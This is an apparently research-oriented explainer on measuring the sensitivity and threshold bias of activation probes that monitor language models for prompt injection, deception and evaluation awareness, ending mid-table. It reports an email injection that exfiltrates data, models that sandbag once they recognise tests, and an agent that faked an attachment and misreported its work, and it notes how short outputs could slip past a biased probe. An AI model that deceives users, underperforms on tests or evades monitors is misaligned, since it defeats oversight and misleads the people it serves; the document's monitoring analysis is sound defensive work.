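# Separating sensitivity from response bias in probes that detect prompt injection, deception and evaluation awareness

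## What a probe's flag can mean

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while producing its next word). Researchers have trained probes to detect malicious instructions hidden in an email, statements that the model represents as false, and prompts that come from a test rather than a real user. The probe gives each input a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitoring system flags the input and takes a further step, such as sending the conversation to a second, slower model for review or stopping the reply.

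Probes need little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway, and companies already use them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has put such probes into the public versions of Gemini. Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

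A flag is ambiguous because the probe's scores may be clearly higher for its target than for other text, or its threshold may be so low that much ordinary text exceeds it too. In the second case, a flag carries little information even if the probe catches nearly every attack. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s, measures the two separately, as sensitivity and response bias.

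### Building a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Whoever builds a probe has to choose which layer and which tokens to use.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, worked with agents, language models that call tools such as an email client on a user's behalf. They took the vector at the point where the agent is about to start its reply, before it has written anything. They labelled each such point 1 if the latest tool result contained an attacker's instruction and 0 otherwise. For GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion parameters, this gave 25,271 training points, 16.3% of them positive. The probe itself is one line of algebra:

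z = w · h + b

Here h is the vector of activations, w holds one weight for each of its components, and b is a constant. A logistic function converts z into a probability between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b to bring the probabilities close to the labels. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and z measures how far along that direction an input lies. Dong, Liu and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and found that the best depth differed between models. It was layer 2 of 32 in one model and layer 38 of 78 in another.

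In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed the direction without fitting, by subtracting the average activation in deployment contexts from the average in testing contexts. A prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with that direction, averaged over all its tokens. A short malicious passage in a long document hardly changes this kind of average, so Kramár and colleagues tried probes that keep only the highest-scoring tokens. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used a small transformer that combines several layers and many tokens. All of these methods produce one number per input, and signal detection theory needs only that number and the true label.

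### The three targets

Prompt injection is an attack that plants instructions in text that a language model will process. In direct injection, the instructions are in the user's own prompt. In *indirect prompt injection*, they are in material the system fetches, and the attack succeeds if the agent follows them instead of its user's request. Kale and Vishwanath describe an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single email could get internal data sent to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. They count as an injection any text in a tool output that asks the agent for something other than what its user requested. A note asking a colleague to bring a laptop to a meeting therefore counts as harmless, even though it is an instruction. Their labels, like those of Dong, Liu and colleagues, record exposure, so an input that contains an injection is a true case whether or not the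 agent obeys.

Deception is harder to define, because the usual notion involves intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues restrict themselves to the *knowing falsehood*, a statement that the model believes to be false. This excludes misleading truths but includes true statements that the model disbelieves. Their clearest example uses two model organisms, which are models that researchers have trained to have a known trait, in this case a hidden goal. Both deny having the same goal, but one of them has it and is lying, while the other is telling the truth. Their words are the same, so the lie can be distinguished from the honest answer only by looking inside the models.

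*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Nguyen and colleagues mention an instance of Claude 3 Opus which, during an information-retrieval task, remarked unprompted that an out-of-place sentence was probably a test. This ability is a concern because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, for instance by deliberately underperforming on dangerous tasks. To build a probe for it, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts, each giving the same task once in the wording of a benchmark and once in the wording of a user asking for help. The labels record how each prompt is worded, not whether the model noticed, so even a probe that classified every prompt correctly would show only that the difference is present in the activations, which is a weaker finding than awareness in the everyday sense.

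### Two overlapping distributions

Acoustics Today (2021) traces signal detection theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers about ideal signal detectors and Spike Tanner applied them to psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In a typical experiment, a listener hears noise, sometimes with a faint tone in it, and says each time whether the tone was there. The theory builds on Gustav Fechner's 1860 idea that the sensation varies at random from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. The listener's evidence therefore forms two overlapping distributions, one for trials with a tone and one for trials without, and any cut-off for reporting a tone produces some errors.

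The same model applies to a probe, with the probe's score in place of the listener's evidence. Scores for inputs with an injection form one bell curve, and scores for inputs without one form another with a lower mean. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The hit rate, H, is the share of inputs with an injection that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of inputs without one that do.

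Two quantities describe the picture. The *sensitivity*, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in units of their spread. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point midway between the centres. Neither requires access to the curves themselves. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, the non-cases centre on 0, the cases centre on d', and the threshold stands at t. Write z(p) for the value below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. (This z is a function, unrelated to the score z of a linear probe.) Then z(FA) = −t and z(H) = d' − t, and it follows that

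d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

A d' of 0 means the two curves coincide. A positive c means a strict threshold, which produces more misses than false alarms if both classes are equally common, and a negative c means a loose one. (Medical writers use "sensitivity" to mean the hit rate, not d'.) The derivation assumes that the curves have equal width, but with real scores the widths often differ.

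Each threshold gives one pair of H and FA, called the *operating point*. As the threshold falls, the operating point moves from the corner where the probe flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, tracing the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen case scores above a randomly chosen non-case. It is 0.5 for chance ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. For two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC depends only on d' and equals Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. Papers on probes often report the AUROC because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it omits some of the information needed to interpret a flag.

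### The same hit rate from two probes

Two hypothetical probes are each run on 1,000 tool outputs with an injection and 1,000 without. Each probe flags 900 of the injections, but probe A also flags 50 of the harmless outputs, while probe B flags 400.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 40% |
| d' | 2.93 | 1.53 |
| c | +0.18 | −0.51 |
| AUROC (equal-width curves) | 0.98 | 0.86 |
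| Hit rate with the threshold moved to 5% false alarms | 90% | 46% |

Both probes detect 90% of injections. Probe A does so with a slightly strict threshold because its two curves are well separated. Probe B reaches 90% largely because its threshold is loose. At probe A's false-alarm rate, it would detect fewer than half of the injections, as the bottom row shows.

Accuracy, like the hit rate, mixes sensitivity with response bias. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when language models decide to call a tool. On one benchmark, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of a model's accuracy on examples where it should call the tool and on examples where it should not). One model rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. They distinguished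 the two kinds of example about equally well but erred in opposite directions, so a developer who saw only the accuracy would not know whether either model should call the tool more or less often.

### Human judges of lies

Researchers studying human lie detection faced the same problem long before anyone probed a language model. In a typical study, people watch videos of speakers and answer "lie" or "truth". Averaged over many studies, they get about 54% right, and they do better on truths than on lies. A reluctance to answer "lie" would produce that gap even if people couldn't tell the two apart, so the gap doesn't show that they are good at recognising honesty.

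*A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) uses a synthetic copy of a real dataset in which 106 judges each saw 20 lies and 20 truths. The judges said "lie" to 862 of the 2,120 lies (41%) and 866 of the 2,120 truths (41%), so they were right about 41% of the lies and 59% of the truths. The average d' was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero, and the average c was 0.25, so the difference in accuracy between lies and truths comes entirely from the criterion.

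Two of the judges show why ranking detectors requires separating sensitivity from response bias. The first judge called 11 of 20 lies "lie" and the fourth called only 9, so the first has the higher hit rate. But the first also called 12 of the 20 truths "lie", while the fourth called only 2. Their d' values are −0.13 and 1.16, so ranking by hit rate puts the two in the wrong order in this sample. With 20 trials of each kind, these figures are rough, and the fourth judge may simply have been lucky.

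### Where a probe's bias comes from

The fourth judge was also cautious, with a c of 0.70. Nobody set that caution, and a researcher can only infer it from the judge's answers. The same is true of language models that answer questions or decide on actions. Dong, Hu and colleagues steered models by adding a direction to their activations. On the tool-calling benchmark, this moved one Mistral model's c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of examples on which it called the tool from 37% to 55%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same two formulas to refusals, treating unsafe requests as the signal and an explicit refusal as the "yes".

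A probe has no such disposition. It gives out a score, and its builder decides where the line goes. The usual ways of deciding differ a good deal:

- Nguyen and colleagues maximise Youden's J, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. With curves of equal width this puts the threshold exactly midway, at c = 0.
- Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the two kinds of error on validation data and give the heaviest weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.
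- Kale and Vishwanath compare the default, a probability of 0.5, with thresholds that flag 1% of normal tool outputs.

Under the 1% rule, probe A from the table would catch 73% of injections, with a c of 0.86. It would look very conservative, entirely because of the rule. The default threshold of 0.5 is also a choice, though a less visible one. The share of positive examples in the training data, and any reweighting of it, affects the constant b, so training on a different mix moves the decision boundary even if the threshold stays the same.

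A probe's bias can also come from inputs that raise the scores of both classes alike. Suppose that longer conversations push every score up by half a standard deviation, with or without an injection. With its threshold unchanged, Probe A's hit rate rises from 90% to 96% and its false-alarm rate from 5% to 13%. The d' is still 2.93, but c has fallen from +0.18 to −0.32. Someone who looked only at the hit rate would think the probe worked better on long conversations. Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against this kind of shift with a contrast score. They add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the end of the transcript, score it once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtract one score from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the context adds to both scores.

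### Three questions about a flag

Anyone who wants to know what a flag means has three things to find out:

1. Do the scores separate the classes?
2. Where does the threshold sit?
3. Does the separation come from the target, or from something that accompanies it?

A high AUROC is little help in predicting how many cases a probe will catch at a given threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified statements by agents and measured an AUROC of 0.979, close to perfect ranking. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with a falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. Halving the false alarm rate reduced detections by two thirds, a much steeper fall than you would see if the two classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width.

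Both d' and c describe how a probe separates two particular sets of inputs, but not what causes the separation. They can be calculated even if the sets also differ in some other way. Conversation length is again an example. If cases and non-cases are equally long on average, a probe that responds partly to length will show a shift in c from short conversations to long ones. If the cases are longer, the same response to length widens the gap between the curves and raises d', which can be mistaken for skill at finding injections.

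Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, argue on these grounds that a high AUROC between clean and attacked inputs is not in itself evidence that a probe detects malicious content. They studied one model on one benchmark and call any wider generalisation a conjecture. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) similarly objects that test prompts usually come in standard benchmark formats while deployment prompts are more conversational, so a probe that responded only to format could separate them. More data of the same kind would not rule this out, because format would still differ between the classes. Ruling it out requires deployment prompts that look like tests or test prompts that look like ordinary use.

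## Calculating sensitivity and bias from published results

A reader can often work out how well a probe separates its classes, and how strict its threshold is, from figures that its authors have already published. The work goes in six steps:

1. Recover the counts behind the published rates.
2. Correct any rate of exactly 0 or 1.
3. Compute d' and c at each threshold.
4. Convert the AUROC to the same scale.
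5. Check whether the resulting values agree.
6. Attach intervals to them.

### Which figures are enough

Both formulas need a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at the same threshold. Some papers instead report precision (the share of flagged inputs that are true cases) and recall (another name for the hit rate). Readers can still calculate the false-alarm rate if the paper gives the size of each class, because the number of false alarms equals the number of hits times (1 − precision) / precision. Suppose a probe has a recall of 80% and a precision of 64% on 200 cases and 1,800 non-cases. It had 160 hits and 160 × 0.36 / 0.64 = 90 false alarms. Its false-alarm rate is 90 / 1,800 = 5%, and d' is 2.49.

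Accuracy alone isn't enough to calculate d'. On equal numbers of cases and non-cases, a probe with 85% hits and 15% false alarms has the same 85% accuracy as one with 99% hits and 29% false alarms, but their d' values are 2.1 and 2.9. Probes with the same F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can differ even more in d'. With 100 cases and 100 non-cases, a probe that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67 and a d' of 0, while a probe that flags half of the cases and none of the non-cases has the same F1 and a d' of about 2.6.

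Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, classify the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate as a measure that mixes sensitivity with bias. Two probes with the same difference can therefore have quite different d' values. The difference is still a reasonable way to choose a threshold, and Nguyen and colleagues use it for that purpose.

| Published figures | What a reader can compute |
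|---|---|
| Counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections | d', c and intervals |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate at one threshold | d' and c, assuming equal spreads |
| Hit rates at several false-alarm rates | d' and c at each, and a test of equal spreads |
| Precision, recall and class sizes | d' and c, assuming equal spreads |
| AUROC alone | Sensitivity, but not c |
| Accuracy alone or F1 alone | Neither |

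### A probe for false reports by agents

*AgentDecept* gives an AUROC and three operating points for the same probe, so readers can check these figures against each other. In the benchmark, agents do everyday tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Amazon, Venmo and similar services. The tasks include something that might tempt the agents to mislead the user, such as an order from someone in authority, a threat to the agent's future use, a corrupted file or a limit on queries. In one task, agents had to forward an email containing a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told its user about the problem, while another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

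A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each run three times by comparing what the agent told its user with the record of what the agent had seen and done. The probe targets falsification, meaning an explicit false claim that the record contradicts. The test set had 37 runs with a falsification and 295 without.

The researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained the probe, a logistic regression, on GLM's activations at layer 27. The probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the highest score is used for the whole run. The results therefore measure how well GLM's activations, while it reads a transcript, predict a second model's verdict on that transcript. They are not evidence about what Gemini represented when it made the false claim.

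### Counts, and rates of 0 or 1

The hit rate is 18.9% at a false-alarm target of 1%, 56.8% at 2% and 100% at 5%. Multiplying these rates by 37 gives 7, 21 and 37 runs. The multiplication is also a useful check, because a result that isn't very close to a whole number probably means the rate has a different denominator or is an average over several test sets.

The false-alarm rates are harder to recover, because the three reported values are targets that the researchers used to set the thresholds. These targets apply to the calibration data and may not hold on other traffic. The calculation below takes them as given.

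A hit rate of 100% would give the probe an infinite d' from only 37 runs, because z(1) is infinite. The usual remedy is the *loglinear correction*, which adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the counts of cases and non-cases. Here 37 of 37 becomes 37.5 of 38, or 98.7%, which gives a z of 2.22. Another common rule leaves rates between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials behind it. For 37 runs, the two rules give nearly the same result.

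The two corrections can differ more elsewhere. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, simulated 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of true d', threshold and sample size. The loglinear correction always underestimated d', while the 1/(2N) rule could underestimate or overestimate it, usually by more. The errors were largest at loose thresholds. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d' of only 0.56. Advocates of the loglinear correction recommend applying it to every condition, including those without extreme rates, so that all are treated the same.

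Any correction also puts a ceiling on d' that depends on the sample size. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, which uses the loglinear correction, tested ten open-weight models on 850 requests each but three frontier models on only 28 to 30, because of the cost. If 30 requests were split evenly into safe and unsafe, a model that made no mistakes would get a d' of 3.7, but with 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe requests it would get 6.6. A difference in d' between a small test and a large one may therefore be partly due to sample size, so the study adds comparisons on matched items.

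### Three thresholds and an AUROC

At the strictest threshold, z(H) is −0.881 and z(FA) is −2.326, so d' is about 1.4 and c is 1.6. The same calculation gives the values in the other columns.

| False-alarm target | 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs caught, out of 37 | 7 | 21 | 37 |
| d' | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| c | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Runs caught if both curves had equal width and the AUROC were 0.979 | 26 | 29 | 33 |

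For the AUROC, the formula AUROC = Φ(d'/√2) turns round into

d' = √2 · z(AUROC)

The z of 0.979 is 2.034, which gives a d' of 2.9. So one probe on one test set has a d' of 1.4, 2.2, 2.9 or 3.9, depending on which published figure the reader calculates it from.

The change in c is expected because the threshold moved, but d' should have stayed about the same if the two distributions had equal spread. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* tests for equal spread by comparing individual listeners' d' values across their confidence ratings. The probe is far from passing this test. With equal spread and the same AUROC, it would have caught 26 runs at the strictest threshold, but it caught 7 (bottom row of the table).

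### The z-ROC line

A reader can see unequal spreads by plotting z(H) against z(FA), one point for each threshold. This plot is called a *z-ROC*. Suppose that the non-cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cases have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a threshold at t,

z(FA) = −t

z(H) = (μ − t) / σ

Substituting the first equation into the second gives z(H) = μ/σ + z(FA)/σ, a straight line with slope s = 1/σ. This slope is the spread of the non-cases divided by the spread of the cases. It is 1 when the spreads are equal, below 1 when the cases vary more, and above 1 when they vary less. If the points bend instead of lying on a line, at least one distribution isn't a bell curve.

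When the slope isn't 1, d' depends on the threshold. Take μ = 2 and σ = 1.5. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, d' comes out as 2.1, and at 20% it comes out as 1.6, with no change in the scores. The measure d_a ("d-sub-a") avoids this by dividing μ by an average of the two spreads, the root mean square:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) · (z(H) − s · z(FA))

In the example, d_a is 1.57 at every threshold. Because AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2), √2 · z(AUROC) estimates d_a, which equals d' only if the spreads are equal (a slope of 1).

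In *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da*, Levi, Danino and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of memory experiments that compared two conditions with the same true sensitivity but different bias. With a sound measure, about 5% of these comparisons should show a statistically significant difference. The common measures, including d' and the area under an empirical ROC curve, showed differences too often, while d_a did well under nearly all the conditions tested. The result for the area probably applies only partly to a probe's AUROC. Psychologists often have only a handful of points from confidence ratings, and joining them with straight lines generally underestimates the area, as Stanislaw and Todorov point out. By contrast, a probe's continuous scores give a point for almost every input.

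### Unequal spreads in language models

In human detection tasks, the cases usually vary more than the non-cases. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* urges caution with d' in such tasks for that reason. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, looked for the same pattern in language models. He gave 8,000 factual questions to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at seven temperatures, giving 168,000 answers. (Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is.) He treated correct answers as cases and wrong answers as non-cases. The score was the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, and the boundaries between 20 score bins served as thresholds.

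The z-ROC slope ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature. A slope below 1 means that scores varied more for correct answers than for wrong ones. Cacioli suggests that the knowledge behind correct answers ranges from strong to marginal, whereas wrong answers are best guesses, with scores clustered in the middle. The two instruction-tuned models had lower slopes than the base model and lower than the roughly 0.8 typical of human recognition memory.

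His main question was whether temperature works like a change of payoffs in a human experiment. If an experimenter pays more for each hit, people say "yes" more readily, which changes c but not sensitivity. Temperature changed both. For the base model, Llama-3-8B, on one set of trivia questions, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 moved c from −2.51 to −1.43 and raised the AUROC from 0.751 to 0.857, while accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. The AUROC rose without the model learning anything. A higher temperature makes the model write different answers, so the two classes contain different text, and it also spreads out the scores, which pulled correct and wrong answers further apart.

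The same problem is likely when comparing a probe's results across sampling settings. If the model generates new text at each setting, a rise in AUROC may come from differences in the text. Moving a threshold over stored scores or replaying fixed transcripts avoids this.

The exact values in this study are less reliable than the direction of the slopes. For Mistral at a temperature of 1.0, d_a was 1.97 with bins of equal width, but bins holding equal numbers of answers gave estimates between 1.45 and 1.59 for that model. A human check also found a missed-match rate of 30.1%, meaning correct answers that the automatic scoring had counted as wrong. The paper's formula for d_a also multiplies z(H) by s, which is right only if s is the spread of the cases divided by that of the non-cases, and the paper defines s as the reverse. Anyone reusing the d_a values should recompute them from the data,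 which Cacioli has made available.

### Why the operating points disagree

The line through the falsification probe's points is very steep. Its slope is 3.9 between the 1% and 2% thresholds and about 5 between 2% and 5%, although the second figure depends on the correction for the 100% hit rate. A slope of 3.9 means that the scores of runs with a falsification are about a quarter as spread out as the scores of the non-cases, which is the opposite of the pattern in people and in Cacioli's models.

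A line can be drawn through any two points, so the slope alone is little evidence that the model fits. But the line can be checked against the other two published figures. Putting s = 3.9 and the 1% point into the formula gives a d_a of 2.9, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.979 and matches the published value to three decimals. At the 5% threshold, the line implies that the probe would catch 96% of the runs, or 35 or 36 of the 37, and it caught all of them. With so few runs, the close match is partly luck. Even so, a single pair of unequal bell curves is consistent with everything *AgentDecept* reports about this probe.

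In this picture, the runs with a falsification have scores in a narrow band, above at least 95% of the non-cases but below a small number of very high-scoring ones. A threshold just under the band catches all 37. A slightly higher threshold, which cuts false alarms from 5% to 1%, misses 30 of them.

Part of the steepness comes from measuring the two rates in different units. The hit rate counts runs, and a run counts as caught if the probe's score exceeds the threshold on any token. The false-alarm rate counts single turns, a turn being one step in which the agent writes a message or calls a tool. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. A useless probe that flagged 1% of turns at random would flag at least one turn in 1 − 0.99¹⁶ = 15% of runs, which is five or six of the 37. The real probe caught seven. If the useless probe flagged 2% or 5% of turns, it would flag 28% or 56% of runs, respectively.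 Putting these rates into the formula gives d' values of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.8, and a z-ROC slope of about 1.75, for a probe with no sensitivity.

The real probe has an AUROC of 0.979, whereas a useless one would have 0.5. If the researchers computed the AUROC from the run scores, as the class sizes they give beside it suggest, it also limits how many non-case runs can exceed the strictest threshold. There are 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs of a case and a non-case, and an AUROC of 0.979 means that the non-case scores higher in only about 229 of them. At the 1% threshold, 30 cases scored too low to be flagged. Every non-case above the threshold outscores at least those 30 cases, so at most seven non-cases (229 / 30, rounded down), or 2.4% of the 295, can exceed it.

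If the neutral turns came from the same 295 runs, we can calculate both rates per run. One per cent of about 4,700 turns is 47 turns, which must come from between three and seven runs. The false-alarm rate per run is then between 1% and 2.4%, and d' at the strict threshold is between 1.1 and 1.4. If anything, mixing turns and runs made the probe look slightly better there, so it can't explain why d' is so far below 2.9, and unequal spreads remain the best explanation.

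The same pattern appears in a second detector, which fires if any of its three probes, for falsification, concealment and equivocation, exceeds its threshold. It caught 7, 14 and 29 of 39 runs at the same three targets and had an AUROC of 0.943. Its d' values are 1.4, 1.7 and 2.3 at those targets, and 2.2 when calculated from the AUROC. None of its hit rates is 100%, so the rise in d' doesn't depend on the correction for extreme rates. However, this detector adds little independent evidence, because nearly all of its positive runs involve falsification.

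### Intervals for the hit rate

With only 37 cases, chance could affect the results considerably. The 95% intervals below use Wilson's method for the hit rate and treat the false-alarm rate as exact.

| False-alarm target | Hit rate | 95% interval | Interval for d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 9% to 34% | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 41% to 71% | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| 5% | 100% | 91% to 100% | 3.0 and up |

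Sampling error in the hits could account for all or most of the difference between neighbouring thresholds, but not for the difference between the first and the last. It also makes the slope of 3.9 too imprecise to quote to one decimal place. The perfect score at 5% is less impressive for the same reason, since a probe that misses one falsification in twelve would still catch 37 out of 37 about once in every 25 tests.

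### How many non-cases a 1% rate needs

The false-alarm rate also has a confidence interval, and when the rate is low, this interval is often wider on the d' scale than the hit rate's. If a probe flags 3 of 295 independent non-cases (1.0%), the exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. With a hit rate of 18.9%, d' is 2.0 at the lower end of that interval and 1.0 at the upper end.

If a probe's true false-alarm rate is 1%, the chance that it flags none of n independent non-cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Supporting a claim of "below 1%" with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 299 non-cases with no false alarms, so the 295 runs here would fall just short. If there is even one false alarm, more than 299 are needed. A claim of "below 0.1%" requires at least 2,995 non-cases with no false alarms. Measuring a rate near 1% to within ±0.5 percentage points takes about 1,500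 non-cases, and measuring it to within ±0.2 points takes about 9,500.

Counting turns instead of runs does not solve the problem, because turns in the same run are not independent. They share a task, a conversation and a writing style, and each turn's activations depend on the text before it. If one turn scores high for the wrong reason, the next probably will too. The 295 runs of 16 turns contain about 4,700 turns, and treating these as independent would give an interval of 0.7% to 1.3% for 47 false alarms, which is too narrow. The bound from the AUROC suggests strong clustering here, because it puts the 47 flagged turns in at most seven runs, an average of at least 6.7 per run.

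Under a standard approximation, n turns carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent turns, where m is the number of turns per run and ρ is the correlation between turns of the same run. With 16 turns per run and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 5.5, so 4,700 turns carry about as much information as 860 independent ones. If all turns in a run always agreed, the equivalent number would be 295.

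Papers rarely report ρ, so it is safer to bootstrap whole runs. The analyst draws 37 runs with replacement from the cases and 295 from the non-cases, keeps every turn of each run drawn, and recomputes the hit rate, the false-alarm rate, d_a and c. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of each measure's values gives its 95% interval. If the threshold was set on the same data, the analyst has to set it again in each repetition, because the threshold is also uncertain. Drawing single turns instead of whole runs would break up the clusters and make the intervals too narrow.

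Sometimes even a whole run is too small a unit to resample. The 477 task variants in *AgentDecept* come from 257 source tasks, 173 of which supply more than one variant. Two runs may therefore share the same request and application data, with a different pressure added to each. An analyst with access to the data should resample source tasks, keeping each task's runs together. This requires every turn's score, along with its run and source task, which a table of hit rates doesn't include.

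## Testing what a prompt-injection probe responds to

A probe may have a high d' because it responds to features that accompany injections rather than to the injections themselves. These *nuisance features* include length, conspicuous formatting and the stage of a task at which injections tend to arrive. To test whether a probe relies on them, an evaluator has to compare injections with harmless inputs that share the same features.

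### How a nuisance feature raises d'

Suppose that a probe's score is

score = aT + bN + noise

T is 1 if the input contains an injection and 0 otherwise. N is 1 if the input has some nuisance feature, such as a long tool output, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly the score responds to T and N, and the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that T and N agree with probability ρ, so that a share ρ of the injected inputs have long outputs and a share ρ of the clean inputs have short ones.

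The average score is then a + bρ for injected inputs and b(1 − ρ) for clean ones, and the difference is

a + b(2ρ − 1)

If ρ is 0.5, long outputs are equally common in both classes, so the difference is a. If ρ is 1, the difference is a + b, and no analysis of the data can separate the two terms. Comparing only inputs with the same N removes b at any ρ below 1.

With N fixed, the nuisance feature affects c but not d', as in the earlier example of long conversations. Going from short to long outputs lowers c by b. The table shows this for a = 1, b = 2 and ρ = 0.9, with the threshold midway between the two class averages.

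| | All inputs | Short outputs only | Long outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 31% | 93% |
| False-alarm rate | 13% | 7% | 69% |
| d' | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| c | 0.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |

This is a weak probe that flags most long outputs and misses most injections in short ones, so an attacker could evade it by keeping the output short. It looks like a good probe with a neutral threshold if you read only the first column.

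The problem is clearest on inputs where T and N disagree, meaning long harmless outputs and short injected ones. On these inputs, the difference between the class averages is a − b, which is −1 in the example, and the AUROC is 0.24. A probe that doesn't respond to the injection at all can still score well on ordinary test data, with an AUROC of 0.998 when a = 0, b = 4 and ρ = 1.

### Equally accurate probes with different nuisance sensitivity

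*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a noise-free example in which one score equals T and another equals T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. The second score is at least 1 for every case and at most α for every non-case, so both scores separate the classes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But only the second score changes when N changes and T stays the same.

Klein then looked for such differences among real probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using topics other than prompt injection. One set of probes was trained to tell surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the nuisance feature. Another was trained to detect what restaurant reviewers thought of the service, with their opinion of the food as the nuisance feature. The training data had a ρ of 0.9. Klein used texts edited to change only the nuisance feature, for instance by swapping pronouns and first names, and measured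 the average change in score. Klein then divided this change by the gap between the target classes. This ratio is b/a in the model above.

For the biographies, 65 of the 70 ordinary probes on Qwen were statistically equivalent to the best one, which had an AUROC of 0.998, but their ratios ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. For the restaurant reviews, nine probes were equivalent to the best, and their ratios ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, so changing the opinion of the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite class. Choosing the most accurate probe did not reliably avoid this, because the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

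The correlation in the training data caused most of the systematic effect. Words like "I" and "we" are about equally common in positive and negative Amazon reviews, but when Klein sampled training reviews so that these words correlated with negative sentiment, the typical ratio was 0.12 to 0.17. With a ρ of 0.5 in training, the net shift mostly disappeared. Klein also found that selecting probes by their AUROC on inputs where T and N disagree lowered the ratio wherever the default choice was sensitive, and reduced ordinary AUROC by an average of at most 0.012. A score of −N would also have a perfect AUROC on those inputs, so a high AUROC there doesn't prove that a probe is sound.

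These results depend on each edit changing only one thing. Two language models screened the edits, but their agreement was only poor to moderate, and they accepted 41% of the restaurant edits. The method also tests only the nuisance features that someone has thought of.

### An AUROC of 0.998 on web pages

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the nuisance feature accompanies every attack. They replayed 80 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on websites, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots as well as text. At each step they gave the model the screenshot and the correct earlier actions, and they inserted an injection at one step of each task. They trained on 48 tasks, validated on 12 and tested on 20. The test tasks contained 20 injected steps and about 200 clean ones.

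The injection was in one of three places: a banner on the screenshot, an entry in the page's accessibility tree (a text description of the page) or the text returned by a tool. Each place had its own linear probe. From here to the end of the section, d' values come from the AUROC unless a hit rate and a false-alarm rate are given, and they assume equal spreads.

| Place of injection | Probe AUROC (95% interval) | d' | AUROC from metadata |
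|---|---|---|---|
| Banner | 0.998 (0.991 to 1.000) | 4.1 | 0.614 |
| Accessibility tree | 0.705 (0.600 to 0.818) | 0.8 | 1.000 |
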